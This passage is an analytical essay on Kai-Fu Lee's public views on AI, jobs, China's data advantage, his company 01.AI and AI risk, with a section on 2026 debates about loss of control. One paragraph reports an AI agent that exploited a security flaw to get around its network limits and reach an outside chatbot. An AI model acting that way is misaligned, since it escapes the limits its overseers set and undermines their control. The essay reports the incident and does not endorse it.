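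Others also took part in China's public discussion of AI. The most prolific WeChat account in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample belonged to the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat. The institute had been introducing Chinese readers to European AI rules since 2017. Zhihu users asked each other what to make of Hawking's warning about human survival, and whether Musk or Mark Zuckerberg was right about AI. Chinese reporters have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work, according to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*.

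In January 2026 the state news agency reported that the government would soon publish a plan on AI and employment, which is Lee's subject. Nothing published connects the plan to Lee, and automation was by then threatening jobs in several industries, which is reason enough for a plan. A case from education has stronger evidence of public debate affecting policy. In 2018 Weibo users heavily criticised Megvii, the company behind the Face++ system that Lee had funded, for a video of its technology watching pupils' faces and emotions. The Ministry of Education afterwards issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. Mao and Shi-Kupfer present this as a response to the outcry. They do not prove it, but the policy did follow a specific complaint about the same matter.

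The government has also begun to speak about control, with Xi Jinping telling Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought that signals from top leaders might speed up technical safety research or bring tighter regulation. If Chinese discussion of AI's dangers widens after such speeches, that will be further evidence that the leadership sets the limits of that discussion.

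Lee's views were close enough to the government's that their effects are hard to separate. On 23 January 2018, he gave an interview at Davos to CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, and his firm published a Chinese transcript under its Chinese name, 创新工场. He said that China's government took the longest view of any, and that its pragmatic plans encouraged entrepreneurs, while disputes about privacy and safety made the United States and Europe timid. He expected pragmatism to make China develop faster. The transcript's word for "safety" can also mean "security", and his example was a hacker turning a driverless car into a weapon, so he was not talking about humans losing control of AI.

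A government that wanted rapid development could agree with nearly everything Lee said in the interview. The interviewer, Tian Wei, was more sceptical than Lee. When he said that people who wanted privacy could choose not to join WeChat or Facebook, she pointed out that everybody else was using them. He praised Britain's consumer protections but thought that similar measures would slow Chinese companies down. Asked why attitudes to AI had soured, he said the greatest worry was unemployment, which he expected to spread over the next 10 to 30 years. When Tian suggested that humans were bound to lose because schools and society change more slowly than technology, Lee replied that humans would win.

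### An interpreter of China

Americans, by contrast, listened to Lee because they wanted someone to explain China, and he knew both countries' technology industries from the inside. In November 2017 he told the MIT conference that China would overtake the United States in robotics within two years, and Klein wondered whether this was hype. *AI Superpowers* made him much better known in autumn 2018. Senator Mark Warner recommended it in a *Politico* reading list, and Lee gave a named lecture at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published it as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*.

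On *60 Minutes* in January 2019, the presenter Scott Pelley called Lee "the oracle of AI". Lee said Chinese AI was becoming almost as good as Silicon Valley's and that people there had not quite noticed. When Pelley asked what Xi Jinping had meant by calling technology the sharp weapon of the modern state, Lee said he was no expert on Xi's thoughts, and CBS News told viewers that he knew "who's boss in China".

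The trade press was more interested in jobs. BigDATAwire's *AI to Displace 40% of World's Jobs, Predicts 'Oracle of AI'* (2019) led with the forecast and then turned to China's rise. In the magazine *Entrepreneur*, Oleck mentioned the forecast alongside Musk's claim that AI was more dangerous than nuclear warheads and called it "yet another worrisome prediction". A year later, Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI* opened an interview with Lee with a complaint that people had overhyped AI's dangers. American editors had the same trouble as Zhu in Beijing, because Lee was alarming about jobs but reassuring about everything else and could therefore illustrate either kind of story.

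Rob Atkinson, who ran a pro-technology think tank in Washington, disliked the jobs argument altogether. In a review summarised in ITIF's *AI Superpowers* (2018), he wrote that computer scientists should leave economics to economists. He added that China's elites were right to cheer AI on, and that the Luddite argument was gaining ground only in the West, partly through books like Lee's. He was wrong that nobody prominent in China was issuing warnings, since Ma had done so in 2017. But if he was even partly right, audiences abroad were more receptive to Lee's jobs argument than audiences in China.

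### The "Saudi Arabia" of data

Most of the attention abroad went to Lee's claim that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. He believed that the great discovery, deep learning, had already been made, so brilliant researchers, America's strength, now mattered less than competent engineers, tireless entrepreneurs and above all data. Given enough computing power and engineers, he argued, whoever had the most data would have the most accurate systems. He wrote that if data was the new oil, China was the new Saudi Arabia, because it had the most internet users and they paid, travelled and ordered food through their phones.

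Fortune (2018) found Lee's argument persuasive and recommended his book. Sheelah Kolhatkar of The New Yorker used his account of Chinese data to argue that American tariffs were a backward-looking weapon.

The most thorough criticism came from Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review in *Foreign Affairs*. They thought Lee was excellent on Chinese technology companies and AI's social effects, but weakest on the rivalry that had made the book famous. They disputed his starting point, arguing that deep learning had grown out of many small and medium-sized innovations and that such innovations were still coming, so America's lead in research still mattered.

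Critics also objected to comparing data to oil, because oil can run almost any engine while a data set is mostly useful for questions about its own subject. Records of what Chinese consumers read help a company predict what they will read next, but have little effect on the military balance. Tencent could not even combine the data held by its own departments. The critics did not share Lee's faith in state funding either, because a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014.

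Matt Sheehan took the idea of a data advantage apart in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019). He scored the two countries on five qualities:

- **Quantity** was mixed. Chinese companies could grow faster at home, but Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide and WeChat 1.1 billion.
- **Depth** favoured China, where apps recorded far more of what people did offline.
- **Quality** favoured the United States, which had more accurate and better organised records.
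- **Diversity** also favoured the United States, because its companies had users all over the world.
- **Access** favoured China, where cities shared camera footage with private firms.

Sheehan admitted that the scoring was rather subjective. The oil metaphor outlasted the claim about China's data advantage, and the South China Morning Post's article on his findings, *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, still began by calling China the new Opec.

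*Messier than Oil*, a paper on military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Lee's line at the start. It argues that the useful comparison is which country first has clean, labelled data for a particular task, and that shopping and payment records would rarely help on a battlefield.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also worried that Lee's overestimate would feed the idea of an arms race. Lee had argued against that idea himself, but only in his last chapter, which they called "too little, too late". The race did become official American policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race", which Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises for treating AI as a contest with one finish line. Lee probably contributed little to this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was already warning in 2017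 that China would dominate AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt, a project associated with him, the RAND Corporation and CSET among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. CSET, which has criticised Lee's argument about data, is therefore more likely than Lee to have influenced Washington.

Lee has not published a detailed answer to these critics. He came closest in an interview in Baillie Gifford's *AI Superpowers* (2023), where he still believed that China's wealth of data would help it narrow the gap with the United States despite new Chinese regulation, a more modest claim than overtaking. By then the kind of data that mattered was also changing. Developers of the most advanced models have largely used up the open web, and the scarce data is now held by companies and institutions, according to USCC's *People's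 Republic of Data*, written for a commission that advises the US Congress. China's factories may give it an advantage in this kind of data, but the advantage Lee described came from hundreds of millions of people using their phones to pay for everyday purchases such as lunch.

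## What Lee has said since ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Lee had based much of his argument on AI's inability to create, plan and reason across subjects. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and programs like it soon began to do these things. In 2023 Lee founded 01.AI to develop large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so since then he has had AI to sell when he speaks about jobs and safety.

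### 01.AI

Investors valued Lee's company, 01.AI, at $1 billion by November 2023, but it soon dropped out of the race to build the largest models. In January 2025 most of the staff who trained them moved to Alibaba. At the lowest point a third of the company's desks were empty, according to *李开复内部讲话* (2026), an account by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) of a speech Lee gave to his employees. Lee turned to selling AI to companies and governments. He told the staff that 01.AI had taken orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025, when its audited revenue was half that, and orders worth more than 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026. He planned to list the company in 2027. About half of its business is outside China, according to *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026).

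In October 2026 the city of Hangzhou and one of its districts agreed to invest several hundred million yuan of state money in 01.AI, which agreed to move its headquarters there (智东西, *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了*, 2026). Lee said that a company about to go public needed a city that understood and supported it (张, *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, 2026). The investment gives him another reason not to alarm officials, but he has had such reasons since 2013, and there is no evidence that it changed what he says.

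In July 2026, 虎嗅网 republished an essay from a WeChat account, *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026), whose headline called Lee an old god of the AI era. The essay argued that 01.AI depends on Lee's name, because he is its chief salesman, few bosses would refuse to see him, and one of its products is called "Kaifu AI". It said that customers who are buying trust in Lee may leave when he does, and that the company is slow to develop abilities of its own. It also accused Lee of selling anxiety by telling bosses that they will either crush their competitors with AI or be crushed.

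Lee had already faced this objection at a product launch earlier that month, when somebody asked him what 01.AI would have left without him. He replied that he was healthy and in his prime, that he mainly made the first approach to clients and looked after the key ones, and that his team was winning a growing share of orders without him, as IT168 reported in *零一万物发布会直击* (2026). He gave no figure for that share, so outsiders can't check the most important part of his answer. If the critics are right, though, that is also good evidence that Lee's reputation still influences chief executives, a much smaller audience than the students who once filled his lectures.

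### Half of all jobs, or more than 40 per cent

In March 2024 the editor of the American magazine Fortune asked Lee, on stage in Hong Kong, whether he stood by his 2017 forecast that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years. *李开复早年预测:到2027年人工智能将取代一半人类工作* (Ma, 2024) reports that he called it "uncannily accurate". He said that people had once criticised him for being too aggressive, but that everybody had come to believe in his timetable since the arrival of AI that writes and draws. He offered no evidence about employment itself. He added that office jobs would probably go faster than manual ones.

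In a recorded interview shown at a Fortune conference in Macau on 2 December 2026, Lee revisited his 2019 forecast that AI could displace 40 per cent of jobs within 15 years. According to *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026), he gave no new figure but called the old one "a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had advanced faster than he predicted.

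These two verdicts are hard to reconcile, because if half of all jobs were going to disappear by 2027, then 40 per cent by 2034 was too low from the start. Because Lee had made both a bold forecast and a cautious one, he could treat rapid progress as proof that he had been right or as a reason to raise his estimate.

He also changed his mind about which jobs were in danger. In 2019 he had written that complex strategic jobs were not at risk at all. In Macau he listed strategy among the work most at risk, along with analysis, brainstorming and "a lot of execution". He proposed that governments tax the wealth AI creates and give the revenue to displaced workers. He thought this tax would raise enough in most countries, but not in poor ones, which would have no AI tycoons to tax. He had been less hopeful in 2017, when he expected only the United States and China to be able to tax such profits.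 Ganglani reports no explanation for the change.

### What Lee told Chinese readers in 2026

Lee was far more reassuring to Chinese audiences that summer. On 7 July, at a press launch for one of 01.AI's products, he said that AI had overtaken people at programming and wrote more than 90 per cent of the code at many companies. Yet he also said that programmers had the least reason of anyone to fear replacement, according to 凤凰网科技's *李开复：AI是工具，程序员无需担忧被替代* (2026). He reasoned that AI is a tool and that there is no limit to the work it can do for us. This would reassure programmers if companies needed more of them as they ordered more software, but one programmer directing many AI systems might produce all the software a company wants.

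The same week, he told customers that their middle managers and ordinary staff were bound to wonder whether they would lose their jobs if an AI project succeeded. In IT168's account of the event, he advised companies to get around this fear by equipping their department heads first, and did not call the fear mistaken.

Lee's new book, *The AI Future Is Here* (Peking University's translation of the main title), came out in August. At the launch on 7 August he gave career advice, much as he had in his letters to students twenty years earlier. He said people cannot beat AI in any field that has data, so they should choose fields without data. He also recommended open-ended work over closed work. A factory line is closed because every step is standard, while plumbing is open-ended because the pipes in every home have different problems. He expected open-ended manual jobs to be relatively safe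 for the next five to ten years, according to 澎湃新闻's *李开复：AI时代，人的优势在“右脑”，做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026). His most important advice was to look for work that depends on trust between people, such as nursing, teaching or selling to large clients.

The advice about trust continues what Lee had said since 2017. The advice about data is hard to reconcile with what he had told programmers a month earlier, since AI has an enormous amount of code to learn from. Neither 澎湃新闻 nor Beijing Daily reported an estimate of how many jobs would be lost.

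A week after the launch, the *People's Daily* printed Lee's essay *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026) ("How to win in the AI era") in a column about books. A reporter for the paper had put it together from an interview. Lee wrote that people who feared for their jobs saw the world's work as a pie of fixed size, so a bigger slice for AI meant a smaller one for them. He thought AI would make the pie several times larger, because people lack the time to carry out even 1 per cent of their ideas and AI could test and develop the rest. Even if AI did 80 per cent of the work, he wrote, people's opportunities and incomes could multiply.

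This requires very fast growth. If people do only a fifth of the work, the total has to grow fivefold for them to have as much to do as now, and tenfold for them to have twice as much. Lee wrote that GDP might grow "several times", which may not be enough. His pie argument is also close to the view he rejected in 2017, that new work would appear in time.

Lee conceded in the *People's Daily* that the biggest gains would go to creative people who could direct AI, and that worrying about inequality was reasonable. But he said little about what governments should do, and he did not propose a tax. He said "some people" had proposed a basic income and an allowance for socially valuable work, although the allowance closely resembles the social investment stipend he had promoted himself in 2018. The only lost work he described was in making short online dramas, where new companies rely on AI and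 need far fewer film crews.

Lee told Chinese readers in this essay that the pie would grow and that they should improve themselves, but in the Macau interview, less than four months apart from it, he told Fortune's audience that well over 40 per cent of jobs might disappear and that governments should redistribute the proceeds. His forecast was already public in Chinese, however, because Fortune's Chinese edition had published his remarks about half of all jobs in 2024. He also gives both audiences some of the same advice. In November, Xinhua ran an interview headlined *对话李开复：人工智能时代需要会“管理AI”的人* (2026), meaning that the AI era needs people who can "manage AI", and in Macau he said that the person directing a company's AI workers would have its most important job.

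Several things could explain the difference. Lee was promoting a book in August, a Party newspaper had edited the essay, and the Fortune interview dealt with his old forecast. The audience's nationality explains less than it might seem to, because the Chinese translations of his essays in 2018 kept his warnings and sometimes expanded on them. These appearances are too few to show which reason mattered most.

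### The forecasts against the evidence

Lee's boldest forecast will come true only if half of all jobs disappear by autumn 2027. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If companies stop hiring beginners but keep their older employees, total employment may hardly change at first. Lee has so far been wrong about the scale, but he had some reason to tell students that a good degree no longer guaranteed a secure job.

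The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, published a forecast in September that Ganglani compared with Lee's. The institute expects the United States to lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and gain about 41 million new ones. Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, so the losses would be between a fifth and a quarter of the total, well below the 40 per cent that Lee now considers too low. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven displaced workers will have an easy route into a new job. McKinsey's numbers are also a projection and can't refute Lee's, but they suggest that his essay in the *People's Daily* and his older warnings could each be partly right, with enough new work overall but a painful time for the people who have to move into it.

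Lee's forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2033 or 2034 have held up much better, and AI has progressed fast enough to make them look cautious. Programming shows how much the two kinds of forecast can differ. If AI really writes nine-tenths of the code at many companies, it can do most of what programmers used to spend their time on, yet those companies still employ programmers.

All of these employment figures come from the United States. They say little about China, where most of Lee's readers are looking for work.

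### His warning in Kazakhstan

In October 2025 Lee spoke at Digital Bridge, a technology conference in Kazakhstan. He said the world's largest technology companies were racing each other without testing their systems properly and "do not pay attention to the development of safe, controllable models", according to Kazinform's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025). He thought this might cause a large-scale crisis that would shock the industry into behaving better.

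Lee clearly had misuse in mind, since he imagined bad actors getting hold of superintelligent models, or someone using them to control society as in George Orwell's *1984*. His complaint about testing implies that he was also worried about accidents. The word "controllable" could cover loss of control too, but in Kazinform's report he never describes an AI system escaping human control by itself. His remedies suggest that he was also thinking of more ordinary harms. He wanted lawsuits and rules like those in finance, and gave the example of credit cards, where a company that has to bear the losses from fraud starts preventing it. That incentive depends on the company surviving and the victims being able to sue, so it doesn't protect against a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

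Lee also said he expected AGI in about five years. He defined it as AI that is better than 90 per cent of people at 90 per cent of tasks, which is a looser standard than matching the human brain at everything. Even so, this was a large change from January 2019, when he had ruled out AGI for the next 30 years. He had set existential risk aside mainly because he thought AGI was far off. His new forecast undercut that reason, but he does not seem to have published another one or a different conclusion about the risk.

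Lee's hosts were also customers of 01.AI. The company is helping Kazakhstan build a language model and a national AI teaching platform, and Lee sits on the country's AI development council, according to 虎嗅网's interview *对话李开复：不再追逐OpenAI，零一万物转身瞄准Palantir* (2026). He calls this business "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls. Warnings about reckless foreign giants help to sell it, though they may still be true.

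By March 2026 he was more specific about whom he blamed. In an interview with the Financial Times, which his own account reposted in Chinese and English as *金融时报对话李开复* (2026), he said it was "almost certain" that a bad outcome from AI would come from an American company. He said bad actors might abuse a system, or somebody might leave a door open by mistake. He thought American firms were more likely to let this happen because they believed the winner would take everything, and because their more advanced models were "more dangerous weapons". Both versions attribute the mistake to human carelessness, but the Chinese one describes it as a programming error that sends the system out of control (*shikong*), a word with no equivalent in the English text.

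At Davos in 2018, Lee had thought the United States was too timid, but now he thought its companies were not careful enough. He praised China in the same way both times.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A former Google DeepMind employee soon issued a similar warning, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026). Chinese media followed the story closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, according to 澎湃新闻's *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026). On 1 October the state newspaper 科技日报 asked whether AI development needed to slow down in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026). Its example was OpenAI, which had stopped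 training its newest model after an agent used a security flaw to get around its network limits and reach an outside chatbot.

Lee could say that he had predicted trouble at an American company, though not quite this kind, since here the AI system itself exploited the opening. The episode also doesn't prove that Chinese companies are safer. Lee himself says their models are less advanced, and a company with weaker models has fewer chances to lose control of one.

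It is unclear whether Lee has commented directly on the alarm. His best-publicised interviews that autumn were about other things. In November he told Americans that Chinese companies are "born to make money" and care less about winning a race to AGI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). In Macau he said that AI had a "fatal flaw", by which he meant that nobody can hold a machine accountable. "What are you going to do? Unplug the machine or remove the software?" he asked, meaning that this would be no punishment. People who worry about existential risk ask instead whether anyone would still be able to unplug it.

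### Chinese voices on existential risk

Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, has addressed that worry directly. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue in which he argued for slowing the development of superintelligence with one of the newspaper's commentators. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). His reason was that people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses. He also said that nobody would ever build an AI system mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let AI make decisions for them (quoted in 华侨网's repost of the report, 2026).

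Lee and Zeng both insist that a human must make the final decision, even though Lee sells AI that advises chief executives on strategy and investment. Lee wants somebody to be answerable to the shareholders and the board, while Zeng fears that people who hand over their decisions to AI will be unable to take them back.

Zeng is not alone among Chinese scholars. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote it with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. None of the three Chinese scholars has had a popular following like Lee's, but Xue's position gave him a more direct route to policymakers than Lee had with his fifty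 million followers.

Official language has also moved towards control. In 2026 Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. Gu Yekai's September commentary in *People's Daily*, *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), added that without reins the horse might turn wild and escape human control, and called for timely measures against this. Gu also wrote that AI has no consciousness and that its dangers depend on the people who use it. Lee had been saying much the same since 2017, but so had many others, and Gu did not mention him.

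Lee dismissed talk of human extinction in 2017, but the subject still appeared in the Party's own newspaper. In January 2026, the *People's Daily* published an opinion piece by Zeng on superintelligence. That August, its books column carried a piece by Lee on how to get ahead at work.
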